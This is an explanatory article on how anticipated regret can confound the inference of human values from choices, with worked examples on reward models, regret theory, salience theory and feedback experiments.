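# Regret aversion as a confound when inferring human preferences from choices

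## Choices as evidence of values, and how regret can mislead

Regret aversion is the tendency to avoid choices one might later regret, for example on learning that the rejected option would have turned out better. Bell (1982), in *Regret in Decision Making under Uncertainty*, argued that a sum of money does not fully describe the outcome of a gamble, because someone who wins a modest prize may also feel a sense of loss on learning what another choice would have brought. People who give up some money to avoid that feeling will show some of the behaviour that decision theorists had found paradoxical.

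Economists have long inferred what people value from what they choose. Developers of AI systems now do the same on a large scale, training programs on human choices so that the programs will pursue what people want. If the wish to avoid regret shaped those choices, a program may infer values that people do not hold.

### Options, states and expected utility

Decision theorists describe a choice under uncertainty by its options, states and outcomes. An option is something the person can do. A state is a fact outside the person's control that affects how things turn out, and an outcome is what the person ends up with, given the option and the state. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* uses the example of a walker deciding whether to carry an umbrella. The numbers in the table are utilities, which measure how much the walker values each outcome.

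| | Rain (probability 0.6) | No rain (probability 0.4) |
|---|---|---|
| Take the umbrella | dry but encumbered: 5 | dry but encumbered: 5 |
| Leave it at home | wet: 0 | dry and free: 10 |

The expected utility of an option is the average of its utilities, each weighted by its probability. Taking the umbrella comes to 5, and leaving it comes to 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4, so the theory recommends taking it. Now suppose the walker puts the outcomes at 4 for encumbered, 2 for wet and 8 for free. The order of the three has not changed, yet leaving the umbrella now comes to 4.4 against 4 for taking it, and the recommendation flips. To know what someone should do under uncertainty, it is not enough to know which outcomes they like better. One also has to know by how much. (The zero point and the unit of the scale are arbitrary, as with temperature.)

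Expected utility theory can be used to advise people on their choices or to describe how they behave. It often fails as a description, but that alone does not make it bad advice. Bell hoped that adding regret would improve the theory for both uses.

### From choices to preferences

Economists also use the theory in reverse, to infer preferences from choices. In the simplest version of this "revealed preference" approach, a person regards X as at least as good as Y if they choose X from a menu that also contains Y. A shopper who buys one basket of goods when they could have afforded another reveals a preference for the first. To rank options this way, economists need choices to be consistent, so someone who picks X over Y on one occasion must not pick Y over X on another. A stronger condition, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Strong Axiom of Revealed Preference* sets out,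 extends this to chains, so a person who chooses X over Y and Y over Z must not then choose Z over X. Regret theory predicts that some people will violate this stronger condition.

Even consistent choices can mislead an observer who does not know the reasons for them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on preferences describes a dinner guest, Erna, who declines the last apple in the fruit basket out of politeness. She would have taken the apple if the basket had also held an orange. An observer who saw only her refusal might conclude that Erna would rather have nothing than an apple, when in fact she did not want to take the last piece of fruit.

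Whether the observer has made a mistake depends on what preferences are. Some economists hold that a preference is just a pattern in choices, and on that view Erna prefers having nothing to having a last apple. Others take preferences to be states of mind that help to cause choices, along with beliefs and other factors. The worry about regret needs some version of the second view, because an observer can misread a choice only if there is something behind it. It also needs values to be defined narrowly enough to exclude regret, as how good each outcome is for a person who receives it without having chosen it. The entry gives a further reason to separate values in this sense from choices. People's choices also reflect concern for others, ideas of justice and loyalty to traditions, so an account that ties preference tightly to choice cannot also tie it tightly to the person's own welfare.

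### How a program learns a score

A reward model is a learned function that gives each option or outcome a score meant to stand for what people want. To build one for a chatbot, developers show people two responses to the same prompt and record which one they prefer. They then adjust the function until the preferred responses tend to score higher. The usual rule connecting scores to choices is the Bradley-Terry model of 1952, which *Rethinking Diverse Human Preference Learning through Principal Component Analysis* (2025) applies to exactly this case. Writing r for the score, the probability that a person chooses A over B is

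P(A over B) = e^r(A) / (e^r(A) + e^r(B)) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))).

The right-hand side is a logistic function of the difference between the scores. Equal scores give A a 50% chance of being chosen, a lead of 1 gives it about 73%, and a lead of 3 gives it about 95%. Only differences matter, so adding 100 to every score leaves the predictions unchanged. Training finds the scores that make the recorded choices most probable, which *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes as logistic regression on score differences. Economists call the same formula the binary logit model. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) stresses that the fitted scores approximate people's preferences, while the true reward remains unobserved.

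Inverse reinforcement learning infers the reward a person was pursuing from their behaviour instead of from stated comparisons. In ordinary reinforcement learning, by contrast, a program receives a reward function and searches for the behaviour that earns the most reward. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues, 2023) traces the inverse problem to Kalman's 1964 work on control, and its arrival in AI to Ng and Russell in 2000. Early methods assumed that people behave optimally. Because people make mistakes, researchers soon moved to the Boltzmann rule, under which a person takes each action with probability proportional to e^(β × value). An action's value includes both its immediate reward and the rewards it leads to later.

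The number β, the rationality coefficient, measures how reliably the person picks the better action. At β = 0 the person chooses at random, and as β grows without limit they always choose the best. With only two options, the Boltzmann rule becomes the Bradley-Terry rule with β multiplying the difference in scores:

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−β(r(A) − r(B))).

The rule also applies to other kinds of evidence. For example, when a person presses a robot's emergency stop, Ghosal and colleagues treat the press as a choice among all the moments when the person could have stopped the robot.

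Either rule is a human model, the learner's assumption about how a person's values produce their choices. Both contain only values and noise. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) points out that a perfectly Boltzmann chooser would have to estimate the value of every action without error. Such a chooser knows what is best but sometimes fails to do it. The formula doesn't allow for a person who knows what is best, expects to feel bad about it later, and so does something else.

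### Where the confound comes in

In statistics, a confound is a factor that produces a pattern the analyst attributes to something else. Regret aversion is a confound when a learner infers human values from choices. If two people with the same values choose differently because one of them anticipates regret, the learner attributes the difference to their values.

Suppose Ana and Ben each travel to work by car or by train. An unpredictable traffic jam blocks the road on one day in ten, and the road is otherwise clear. Both assign a utility of 10 to a clear drive, 9 to the train and 3 to a jam, so driving has an expected utility of 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 3 = 9.3, compared with 9 for the train. Ana considers only these utilities. Ben also expects that if he got stuck in a jam, he would regret not taking the train, which would lower his utility by another 5. (If he takes the train and the road turns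 out to be clear, he has missed only one point, too little for him to regret.) For Ben, driving therefore has an expected utility of 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × (3 − 5) = 8.8, less than the train's 9. If both follow the Boltzmann rule with β = 1, Ana drives on about 57% of days and Ben on about 45%.

A learner whose model of humans leaves out regret will infer from Ben's 45% that the score difference between driving and the train is −0.2. If it already has the right scores for a clear drive and a train ride, it will infer that Ben scores a jam at −2. His actual score is 3, and the learner is wrong by five points because it has counted his anticipated regret as part of the jam's score.

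As long as Ben faces the same choice every morning, the error does no harm and is hard to notice, because the wrong score predicts his behaviour perfectly. *From Approximation to Emergence* recommends judging a reward model by its accuracy on comparisons held back from training, its calibration and the behaviour it leads to. However many of Ben's ordinary mornings it was tested on, this learner would do as well on the first two measures as one that had his values right. The error causes trouble when someone uses the score for a different decision. Suppose the trains stop running one day and Ben must either sit in a jam he knows about in advance or cancel the trip, an outcome he values at 1. He would sit in the jam, but an assistant acting on the learned score would cancel the trip.

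Observing Ben on more mornings does not help, because it only makes the learner's estimate of −2 more precise. Assuming more noise does not help either. Noise moves choices towards an even split but never past it, so at any positive β, a person with Ana's scores and no regret would drive more than half the time, and Ben does not. Assuming less noise makes the problem worse. Ghosal and colleagues prove that when a person picks an option that is inferior by their true reward, the likelihood of that true reward falls exponentially as the assumed β rises. The more rational the learner assumes Ben to be, the more strongly it treats each train journey as evidence against his actual values. Ghosal and colleagues caution against treating all human behaviour as values plus noise, and call for more nuanced models of bias.

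### Regret and its neighbours

Anticipated regret is the regret a person expects to feel if the option they reject turns out better. Experienced regret is what they actually feel afterward. Only anticipated regret can influence the choice being made, and the person may predict it wrongly. Ben, for example, might hardly think about the train once he is in the jam. Machine-learning researchers also use "regret" in a different sense, to mean how far a decision's expected value falls short of that of the best available decision.

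Regret differs from similar feelings in the comparison behind it. Bell's *Risk Premiums for Decision Regret* (1983) deals with people who fear making the wrong decision, in the sense that another alternative would have given them a better outcome. They compare what they got with the forgone outcome, which is what the rejected option would have yielded in the state that occurred. Disappointed people instead compare what they got with what they had expected. Bell's *Disappointment in Decision Making Under Uncertainty* (1985) observed that $10,000 may please a person much more as the top prize in a lottery than as the lowest. In an example from the book-chapter version, a $5,000 bonus delights an employee who expected nothing and disappoints one who expected $10,000. The employee had no choice to make, so on this account has nothing to regret. *On bad decisions and disconfirmed expectancies*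 (Zeelenberg, van Dijk and colleagues, 2000) draws the same distinction.

Psychologists agree less on whether people must feel responsible for an outcome to regret it. In 1997, Connolly, Ordóñez and Coughlan challenged the idea that they must, and Zeelenberg, van Dijk and Manstead took up the dispute in *Reconsidering the Relation between Regret and Responsibility* (1998).

Neither risk aversion nor loss aversion requires emotion. A risk-averse person prefers a sure sum to a gamble with the same average payoff. In expected utility theory, this happens because each extra dollar is worth less to the person than the one before. Bernoulli gave the example in 1738 of a ticket with an even chance of 20,000 ducats or nothing, which it may be sensible for a rich man to buy for 9,000 ducats but not for a pauper. Loss aversion is the tendency to give a loss more weight than a gain of the same size,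 measured from a reference point that is usually what the person has now.

These tendencies can favour opposite choices. Suppose the employee can take a bonus of either a fixed $5,000 or a share of the profits. The share pays $4,000 in an ordinary year and $12,000 in an exceptional one, which happens one year in eight, so it also averages $5,000. She will hear the company's results whichever she picks. Risk aversion favours the fixed sum, and so does a dislike of disappointment, because the fixed sum always matches what she expected. Loss aversion favours neither option if she measures from her present wealth, since both bonuses are gains, but it favours the fixed sum if she already thinks of the $5,000 as hers.

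Anticipated regret can lead her to the opposite choice. If she takes the share, she will probably end up $1,000 behind the option she rejected. If she takes the fixed sum, she has a one-in-eight chance of ending up $7,000 behind. If one large regret matters more to her than seven small ones, she will take the share. If she takes the fixed sum and the exceptional year arrives, she may regret her choice even though she lost nothing, took no risk and received exactly what she expected.

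Real choices seldom separate the motives so cleanly. Bell proposed measuring regret by the sum a person would give up to avoid it. In *Reply—Putting a Premium on Regret*, Bell reports that the economist Paul Anand thought regret was probably widespread but objected that this measurement might also pick up other things, particularly disappointment.

Ben's case also assumes that anticipating regret changes what people do, which experiments would have to test. If it does, researchers still need a way to measure regret separately from utility, because a commuter who feels no regret but assigns a jam a utility of −2 would drive on exactly as many days as Ben. Even with a perfect measure, it would still be an open question whether a learner should exclude regret from Ben's values, because regret is unpleasant for him and he may want an assistant to help him avoid it.

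## Regret theory: utility, regret and a worked choice

The 5 points of utility that Ben lost to regret in a traffic jam were arbitrary. Regret theory replaces such figures with a rule for how heavily a missed opportunity of any size weighs in a choice. Bell's *Regret in Decision Making under Uncertainty* presented one version in 1982, and the economists Graham Loomes and Robert Sugden published another that year as an alternative theory of rational choice.

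### The rule

Someone choosing between options A and B compares them one state at a time. In a given state, A would yield an outcome a and B an outcome b. The person takes the difference in utility, u(a) − u(b), converts it into a weight with a function Q, and multiplies the result by the state's probability p. They choose A over B when the total over all the states is positive:

Σ p · Q(u(a) − u(b)) > 0.

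If the total is negative they choose B, and if it is zero they are indifferent.

The u in this formula stands for values in the narrow sense of the previous section, which leaves out regret. Loomes and Sugden called it choiceless utility, because it is what an outcome is worth to someone who did not choose it. Bell described u as a measure of how strongly the person prefers one outcome to another. In *A Quantitative Measurement of Regret Theory*, Bleichrodt, Cillo and Diecidue (2007) point out that both readings give u a meaning beyond choice, although Loomes and Sugden showed in an appendix how to derive u from choices alone.

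The regret function, Q, converts the difference in choiceless utility between two options in one state into that state's weight in the choice. Q always increases, so a bigger advantage gets more weight. It is also symmetric, meaning that Q(−d) = −Q(d). If A is 10 points ahead of B in some state, that state counts for A exactly as much as it counts against B. Without symmetry, the choice could depend on which option the person considered first. Symmetry also makes Q(0) zero, so states in which both options give the same utility don't affect the choice.

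If Q is linear, say Q(d) = d, the total splits into Σ p·u(a) − Σ p·u(b). This is the expected utility of A minus the expected utility of B, so the person behaves exactly as expected utility theory predicts. Every departure from that theory therefore comes from Q being nonlinear. Under regret aversion, Q is convex for positive differences, so one large difference outweighs several small ones that add up to the same total.

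When Q is nonlinear, the total no longer splits into a part for A and a part for B. Each option's appeal depends on the alternative, and in general no set of fixed scores for the options will reproduce the person's choices. This makes preference cycles possible. In *An axiomatic foundation for regret theory*, Sugden (1993) derived a form of regret theory for choices between two options from axioms similar to those Leonard Savage had used for expected utility. He dropped transitivity, the requirement that preferences be consistent along a chain of options, but had to strengthen some of the other axioms.

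Q itself looks rather abstract, and an equivalent form of the theory brings the emotion back into view. Suppose that a person who gets x, and would have got y from the other option, experiences a utility of

u(x) + R(u(x) − u(y)).

The second term, R, is negative when the person's outcome is worse than the forgone one, which is regret. It is zero or positive when their outcome is better, which Loomes and Sugden called rejoicing. The person picks the option with the higher average experience. Subtracting one option's average from the other's gives the original rule, with Q(d) = d + R(d) − R(−d).

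In 1987 Loomes and Sugden replaced Q(u(a) − u(b)) with a more general function of the two outcomes, Ψ(a, b), which need not depend on a difference in utilities. They kept the symmetry and expressed regret aversion as the condition that if x is better than y and y is better than z, then Ψ(x, z) exceeds Ψ(x, y) + Ψ(y, z). Peter Fishburn's 1982 skew-symmetric bilinear theory has a similar mathematical form, but it compares options using only the probabilities of their outcomes, without matching the outcomes state by state.

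### Two choices, both against expected value

Clara values money at face value, so her choiceless utility for an amount is just the amount. When the forgone outcome is larger than what she got, she feels regret equal to 0.1 times the square of the shortfall. Missing out by 10 costs her an extra 10 points, while missing out by 60 costs her an extra 360. She gets no special pleasure from coming out ahead. Her regret function is therefore

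Q(d) = d + 0.1d² for positive d,

which gives Q(40) = 40 + 160 = 200 and Q(60) = 60 + 360 = 420.

Someone offers Clara a choice between a sure 40 and a one-in-three chance of 100, with nothing otherwise. On another day, the choice is between a sure 60 and a two-in-three chance of 100. The table shows the calculation of the sure option's total for each choice.

| | If the gamble wins | If the gamble loses | Total for the sure option |
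|---|---|---|---|
| Sure 40, or a 1/3 chance of 100 | 60 behind: 1/3 × −420 = −140 | 40 ahead: 2/3 × 200 = +133.3 | −6.7 |
| Sure 60, or a 2/3 chance of 100 | 40 behind: 2/3 × −200 = −133.3 | 60 ahead: 1/3 × 420 = +140 | +6.7 |

Clara gambles in the first case and plays safe in the second. Both times she takes the option with the lower expected value, since the first gamble is worth 33.3 on average against a sure 40, and the second is worth 66.7 against a sure 60. In each case she avoids the option that could leave her 60 behind and accepts the one that could leave her only 40 behind. She does this without being fond of risk or afraid of it.

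The regret form gives the same result. In the first choice, taking the sure 40 gives her an average experience of 1/3 × (40 − 360) + 2/3 × 40 = −80. Taking the gamble gives her 1/3 × 100 + 2/3 × (0 − 160) = −73.3, which is 6.7 better.

Even if regret theory is right, Clara's choices do not show that she dreads regret. R affects Q only through the difference R(d) − R(−d). Someone who never regrets anything but gets an extra 0.1d² of pleasure from finishing d ahead of the alternative would have the same Q as Clara and make all the same choices.

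### The utility an observer would infer

Now suppose an observer knows nothing about regret and assumes that Clara maximises expected utility. The observer can set the utility of 0 at 0 and of 100 at 1. When Clara turns down a sure 40 for a one-in-three chance of 100, the observer concludes that her utility for 40 is below 0.333. When she prefers a sure 60 to a two-in-three chance of 100, the observer concludes that her utility for 60 is above 0.667. Her true utilities for 40 and 60 are 0.4 and 0.6.

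What the observer infers depends on which utility functions they consider. Economists often assume a power function, here u(x) = (x/100)^k, with a single exponent k to estimate. An exponent below 1 makes a person risk-averse over gains, and an exponent above 1 makes them risk-seeking. The first choice requires 0.4^k to be less than 1/3, which holds only if k is greater than ln 3 / ln 2.5, or about 1.20. The second requires 0.6^k to be more than 2/3, which holds only if k is less than ln 1.5 / ln(5/3), or about 0.79, so no exponent satisfies both.

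A learner that allows for noise can still fit a model to these contradictory choices. Suppose it combines the power function with the Boltzmann rule from the previous section, and fits both the exponent and the rationality coefficient β to a record in which Clara faces the two choices equally often and always decides as she does here. Whatever the exponent, the model gets at least one choice wrong, and that error worsens the fit by more than a correct prediction of the other choice could improve it. The best fit is therefore β = 0, so the learner would conclude that Clara chooses at random, even though she is perfectly consistent.

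A more flexible learner predicts Clara's choices better but describes her less accurately. It can fit a curve of any shape, and for each sure amount s it finds the probability p at which Clara is indifferent between s and a gamble that wins 100 with probability p. Under expected utility theory, that probability is the utility of s. Clara is actually indifferent when p·Q(100 − s) = (1 − p)·Q(s), so for a sure 40 the learner finds p = 200 / (200 + 420) = 0.32. The same calculation for other amounts gives these values.

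| Amount | Clara's choiceless utility | Utility the learner infers |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.20 | 0.08 |
| 40 | 0.40 | 0.32 |
| 60 | 0.60 | 0.68 |
| 80 | 0.80 | 0.92 |

Every extra unit of money is worth the same to Clara, but the inferred curve is S-shaped, flat at both ends and steep in the middle. Someone who took the curve at face value would think that the first 20 means little to her and that going from 40 to 60 means a great deal. They might explain this by supposing that she has a bill of 50 to pay.

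The false curve perfectly predicts Clara's choices between a sure amount and some chance of 100, but it fails when the prizes change. If she is offered a sure 20 or an even chance of 35, the learner expects her to gamble. The inferred curve gives 35 a utility of 0.24, so an even chance of it is worth 0.12, more than the 0.08 for a sure 20. Clara takes the 20, for which her total is 1/2 × 60 − 1/2 × 37.5 = +11.25. An assistant that relied on the curve to decide for her would pick the gamble. That would be a mistake even if she had no part in the decision and so nothing to regret, because the gamble is worth only 17.5 to her on average, less than the sure 20.

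A test with a wide enough range of choices would expose Clara's false utility, as it would Ben's false score for a jam. But a failed prediction would show only that the developers' human model was missing something, and they would still have to work out that it was regret.

### What a convex Q was meant to explain

By 1982 researchers had collected several patterns of choice that expected utility theory could not explain. Much of regret theory's appeal was that one assumption, the convexity of Q, explained many of them. Clara's regret function reproduces each of the patterns below.

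The best-known violations of expected utility theory come from the French economist Maurice Allais. *Salience Theory of Choice Under Risk* (Bordalo, Gennaioli and Shleifer, 2010) discusses a version by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky. People choose between a sure $2,400 and a lottery that pays $2,500 with probability 0.33, $2,400 with probability 0.66 and nothing with probability 0.01. Most take the sure money. The experimenters then remove a 0.66 chance of $2,400 from both options, which leaves a 0.34 chance of $2,400 against a 0.33 chance of $2,500, and most people now choose the chance at $2,500. Expected utility theory rules out this switch because the removed chance added the same amount of expected utility to each option.

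Clara switches too. In the first problem, the lottery puts her $100 ahead with probability 0.33 and $2,400 behind with probability 0.01. Since Q(100) is 1,100 and Q(2,400) is 578,400, the lottery's total is 363 − 5,784 = −5,421, and she takes the sure money. In the second problem, if separate draws decide the two prizes, only the $2,500 option pays with probability 0.218, and only the $2,400 option pays with probability 0.228. The extra weight on the $2,500 gap more than makes up for its slightly lower probability, so the total for the $2,500 option is about +5,033 and she chooses it. If a single draw decided both prizes, with the winning numbers overlapping as much as possible, the gaps would be the same as in the first problem and Clara would not switch.

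In Allais's other paradox, the common ratio effect, people reverse their choice when all the chances shrink in proportion. Clara prefers a sure 60 to a two-in-three chance of 100. Suppose both chances are halved, so she chooses between a one-in-two chance of 60 and a one-in-three chance of 100, again on separate draws. Halving the chances also halves both expected utilities, so her preference should stay the same. But if she picks the 60, she could now get nothing when the other option would have paid 100, and Q(100) is 1,100. Her total for the smaller prize drops from +6.7 to −76.7, and she chooses the chance of 100.

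People also buy lottery tickets and insurance, both of which lose money on average. An expected utility maximiser with the usual risk-averse utility function would not buy the ticket, and a risk-seeking one would not insure. Suppose 5 buys either a one-in-a-hundred chance of 100 or cover against a one-in-a-hundred chance of losing 100. For Clara these are the same decision, because either purchase leaves her 95 better off than not buying in the rare event and 5 worse off otherwise. The total is 0.01 × 997.5 − 0.99 × 7.5 = +2.55, so she buys both, at five times their expected value. Economists later applied the same reasoning to markets. Bleichrodt and colleagues list papers that use regret to explain why people choose low insurance deductibles, invest too little in stocks, and sell winning stocks too early while holding on to losing ones. Most of these papers assumed that Q is convex, but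 nobody had yet measured its shape in 2007.

A stranger pattern is the preference reversal, which psychologists reported in 1971. People offered two bets of similar average value often choose the safer bet but put a higher price on the riskier one. In one example, a single roll of a die settles both bets. The risky bet pays 100 on a one or a two, and the safe bet pays 51 on anything from one to four. Clara chooses the safe bet. The two bets differ only when the die shows one to four, and for her, gaining 51 on a three or a four slightly outweighs giving up 49 on a one or a two. To set a price, however, she has to compare each bet with a sure sum. She would accept about 41 for the risky bet, close to the sure 40 that she turned down earlier, but only about 31 for the safe one. An economist would conclude from her prices that she values the risky bet more, but from her choice that she values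 the safe bet more.

### The same choices from attention

Salience theory, proposed by Bordalo and colleagues, explains much the same anomalies without regret, so those anomalies are weak evidence for regret theory. It assumes that people have limited attention and that states in which the options' payoffs differ sharply attract more of it. People then overweight those states, as if they were more likely than they are, and underweight states in which the payoffs are close. In the first Allais problem, the state in which the lottery pays nothing while the sure option pays $2,400 stands out, so people choose the sure option. In the second problem, the chance of $2,500 stands out, so they choose the riskier option.

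Herweg and Müller (2019), in *A Comparison of Regret Theory and Salience Theory for Decisions under Risk*, proved that the overlap follows from the mathematical structure of the two theories. Any regret function Q(d) can be written as the gap d multiplied by Q(d)/d. If Q is convex, Q(d)/d rises with the gap, as salience theory requires attention to do. The same choices can therefore be attributed either to a person who perceives the odds correctly and gives extra weight to large regrets, or to one who feels no regret and pays extra attention to large gaps.

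Clara's ratio is Q(d)/d = 1 + 0.1d, which gives a weight of 7 to a gap of 60 and 5 to a gap of 40. In her first choice, the gamble wins with probability 1/3 and loses with probability 2/3, and the weights are 7 for the win and 5 for the loss. Multiplying each probability by its weight, then rescaling the results to add up to one, makes the win seem 41% likely instead of 33%. At 41%, a chance of winning 100 looks better than a sure 40. In the second choice, the win has a weight of 5 and the loss a weight of 7, so the win seems 59% likely instead of 67%, and the gamble looks worse than a sure 60. Someone who was incapable of regret but misjudged the odds in this way would make the same choices as Clara.

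Herweg and Müller's proof covers every choice between two options, for any convex Q. A perfect fit to the 1982 version of regret theory therefore cannot establish that regret caused those choices, however many of them a researcher or a reward learner collects.

The translation does not always work in the other direction. Salience theory usually includes diminishing sensitivity, so a gap between two payoffs attracts less attention when both are further from zero. The difference between $20 and $40 stands out more than the difference between $1,020 and $1,040. Herweg and Müller examine a standard example of the theory, in which money has linear value. Adding a dollar to two different gains makes the gap between them less salient, which a regret theorist could reproduce only with a u that flattens out as the amounts grow. But adding a dollar to a gain and a loss leaves the salience of the gap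 unchanged as long as the loss remains a loss. That would require u to be a straight line, so no single u can fit both cases. The more general regret theory of 1987 can represent these preferences, so salience theory lies between the two versions of regret theory.

Bordalo and colleagues count diminishing sensitivity as an advantage over regret theory, which they say has trouble explaining why people avoid fair fifty-fifty gambles over gains. The criticism applies to Clara, who is exactly indifferent between a sure 50 and an even chance of 100, but not to regret theory in general, because a person whose u flattens out for larger gains will turn such gambles down. Herweg and Müller show that if u also flattens out for larger losses, the salience version of the theory has diminishing sensitivity too. This requires u to bend differently on either side of zero, which makes zero a reference point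 that regret theory did not originally need.

An experiment by Bordalo and colleagues shows how hard it is to tell the theories apart using choices alone. They offered people a sure sum or a gamble with the same average value, in which the worse outcome was always $20 below the sure sum. They varied the sum from $20 to $10,500 and the chance of winning from 1% to 67%, and collected at least 70 responses to each of the 35 combinations. Fewer people gambled as winning became more likely. With a 5% chance of winning, 20% of people gambled when the sure sum was $20 and 65% did when it was $2,100. Clara would make the same choice in both cases, because only the gaps matter to her and they are the same. But a regret-averse person whose u is the square root of the money, and whose Q(d) is d^1.5, would refuse the gamble at $20 and take it at $2,100, as most people did. The results are therefore evidence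 against combining regret with a linear u, but they don't rule out regret.

For a program meant to learn only Clara's choiceless utility, the ambiguity may not matter much. In Herweg and Müller's translation, the salience-driven person has the same utility function for money, u, apart from an arbitrary shift of the zero point. A learner that used either theory as its human model would find that Clara values money linearly. But the right way to help her depends on which explanation is true. If Clara is avoiding regret, then taking the sure 40 and watching the gamble win really would hurt her. If her attention is distorting the odds, she is making a mistake that would cost her money on average, and she might be glad of a correction.

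The theories also differ over whether Clara's choice depends on what she expects to learn afterwards. In salience theory, she compares 40 with a forgone 100 at the moment of choice, so knowing that she will never learn how the gamble turned out gives her no reason to choose differently. It does give her a reason if she is trying to avoid regret. An experimenter can test for this difference by varying what people will learn while keeping every payoff and probability the same.

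## Expecting to learn what the other option would have paid

To regret rejecting an option, a person needs some idea of how it would have turned out. If Clara takes a sure 40 and never learns the result of the gamble she turned down, she cannot regret missing out on 100. Regret aversion should therefore make her choice depend on the feedback condition, meaning whether she expects to learn only the outcome of the option she chose or also that of the one she rejected. A taste for risk would not have this effect.

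### The same gamble with its result hidden

In the previous section, Clara would see the gamble's result whichever option she took. Suppose instead that she sees it only if she gambles. The sure 40 is then worth 40 to her, with no regret to subtract. The gamble is worth the same as before, because if it loses she still knows that she could have had 40.

| Clara's average experience | Result always shown | Result hidden if she takes the 40 |
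|---|---|---|
| Sure 40 | −80 | 40 |
| 1/3 chance of 100 | −73.3 | −73.3 |

She gambles in the first case and takes the sure sum in the second, although every payoff and probability is the same.

Changing the feedback also distinguishes Clara from the person in the previous section who feels no regret but gets an extra 0.1d² of pleasure from finishing d ahead. When the result is always shown, this person averages 146.7 from the sure 40 and 153.3 from the gamble, and so prefers the gamble by the same margin as Clara. Hiding the result from anyone who takes the sure 40 removes the pleasure of seeing the gamble lose, so the sure 40 is worth only 40 to this person. This person then prefers the gamble more strongly, while Clara stops gambling.

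People can also regret an outcome they only imagine. Battigalli, Dufwenberg and Lin (2026), in *Regret in Games*, define regret as the gap between what a person gets and what they believe they would have got by choosing differently. If Clara takes the 40 and hears nothing, she believes the gamble would have paid 33.3 on average, so she still has nothing to regret. If she takes a sure 60 over a two-in-three chance of 100 and the result stays hidden, she believes she gave up an average of 66.7. Her regret is then about 4 points by her formula, compared with an average of 107 if she expects to see the result.

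In their theory, what one person will learn can change what another person does. Suppose a job seeker with an offer from an agency asks for more time to find out whether a better job is available elsewhere. If the agency refuses, he must decide without knowing. If he would later learn whether the better job was available, he would turn the offer down to avoid regret, so the agency does better to give him the time. If he would never find out, he would accept the offer, so the agency refuses his request.

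### Feedback on the risky gamble or on the safe one

Feedback encourages gambling in Clara's case because it concerns the gamble. In *Consequences of regret aversion*, Zeelenberg, Beattie and colleagues (1996) separated the riskiness of an option from the chance of regretting it. People chose between a risky gamble and a safer one, and always learned the result of the gamble they chose. One group also expected to learn the risky gamble's result if they rejected it, and another group expected to learn the safer gamble's result if they rejected that. The first group could avoid regret by choosing the risky gamble, since the safer gamble's result would then stay hidden. For the same reason, the second group could avoid regret by choosing the safer gamble.

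Suppose Clara chooses between a one-in-four chance of 100 and a one-in-two chance of 50, settled by separate draws. Each is worth 25 on average. If she will always see the result of the riskier gamble, taking the safer one gives her an average of 156 points of regret, and taking the riskier one gives her none. If she will always see the result of the safer gamble instead, taking the riskier one gives her an average of 94 points, and taking the safer one gives her none. She should therefore take the riskier gamble in the first case and the safer one in the second.

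Choices in the 1996 experiments shifted in this way, towards risk in one condition and away from it in the other. A general increase in boldness or caution could not produce both shifts. Curiosity could not produce them either, because it should have pushed people towards the option that exposed them to regret. For example, a person who will always hear about the risky gamble learns both results by choosing the safe one. It is harder to rule out that the promise of feedback simply drew people's attention to one of the gambles.

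Inman and Zeelenberg (1998), in *Wow, I Could've Had a V8!*, found a similar pattern in consumer choices such as long-distance telephone providers and personal computers. More people chose the riskier product when they expected to hear how it performed, and fewer did when they expected to hear about the less risky one. The effect was larger when switching products later would cost more, which makes sense if people worry less about mistakes they can easily undo. Tochkov (2009), in *The effects of anticipated regret on risk preferences*, gave the two kinds of feedback to social and problem gamblers. Problem gambling was associated with choosing the risky gamble under both kinds of feedback, which Tochkov took as a sign of lower sensitivity to anticipated regret.

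*Probability of regret* (Ritov, 1996), published in the same year as the original experiments, compared people who expected to learn the results of both lotteries with people who expected to learn only the result of the one they chose. In two experiments, those who expected to learn both results chose the high-risk, high-gain lottery more often. Ritov had picked pairs in which the low-risk lottery was nearly as likely as the high-risk one, or more likely, to leave people worse off. A third experiment suggested that the shift depended on this likelihood. The people in Ritov's study may therefore have cared about how likely they were to end up behind, whereas Clara cares mostly about how far behind she would be.

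*Consequences of Regret Aversion 2* (Zeelenberg and Beattie, 1997) extended the research from abstract gambles to investment and bargaining. In one experiment, people proposed how to divide a sum of money with someone who could accept the offer or leave both with nothing. After their offers were accepted, the proposers learned how much less they could have offered. Those who could have saved 10 guilders felt more regret than those who could have saved 2, and they offered less to a new partner in the next round. This is weaker evidence about anticipated regret, because the proposers had already experienced regret. They had also learned that a person might accept a low offer, which is a good reason to offer less.

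### Lotteries that reach people who did not play

The Dutch Postcode Lottery draws a postcode, and everyone who lives there and has bought a ticket wins. Residents without a ticket find out that they would have won, and that their neighbours did. In the Dutch State Lottery, someone who doesn't buy a ticket has no number to check. Zeelenberg and Pieters compared the two lotteries in *Consequences of regret aversion in real life* (2004), using four studies that ranged from street interviews with 100 people in two towns to a survey of 200 players of each lottery. They concluded that anticipated regret influences decisions to play the Postcode Lottery, and that this depends on the feedback it gives. But people chose which lottery to play, so the two groups may have differed in other ways. Living next door to a winner might also make someone envious, even if they felt no regret.

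Van de Ven and Zeelenberg (2011), in *Regret aversion and the reluctance to exchange lottery tickets*, had more control over what people could find out. They offered participants a bonus for swapping one lottery ticket for another, and many refused. More people agreed when the original ticket came in a sealed envelope, so they couldn't later learn that they had given away a winner. In a second experiment, more people swapped when keeping the ticket could also lead to regret. In both experiments, anticipated regret statistically accounted for at least part of the effect. This is some of the most direct evidence that anticipated regret matters, though people who are vaguely reluctant to part with a ticket may also name regret when asked why.

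Some employers and health programmes have adapted the postcode lottery by entering everyone in a draw but paying only the winners who, say, exercised or took their medicine. They tell the other winners what they missed. *Limits on Regret as a Tool for Incentive Design* (Araujo, Imas and Wilson, 2024) tested whether this feedback makes a lottery more attractive. Students in Pittsburgh stated how much money they would turn down to enter a lottery with prizes of $2.50, $25 and $250 and an average value of 61 cents. Half the main treatments gave each student a printed ticket with fixed numbers, so students who took the money instead would still see whether they would have won. In the other half, only students who entered the lottery learned how their entry did.

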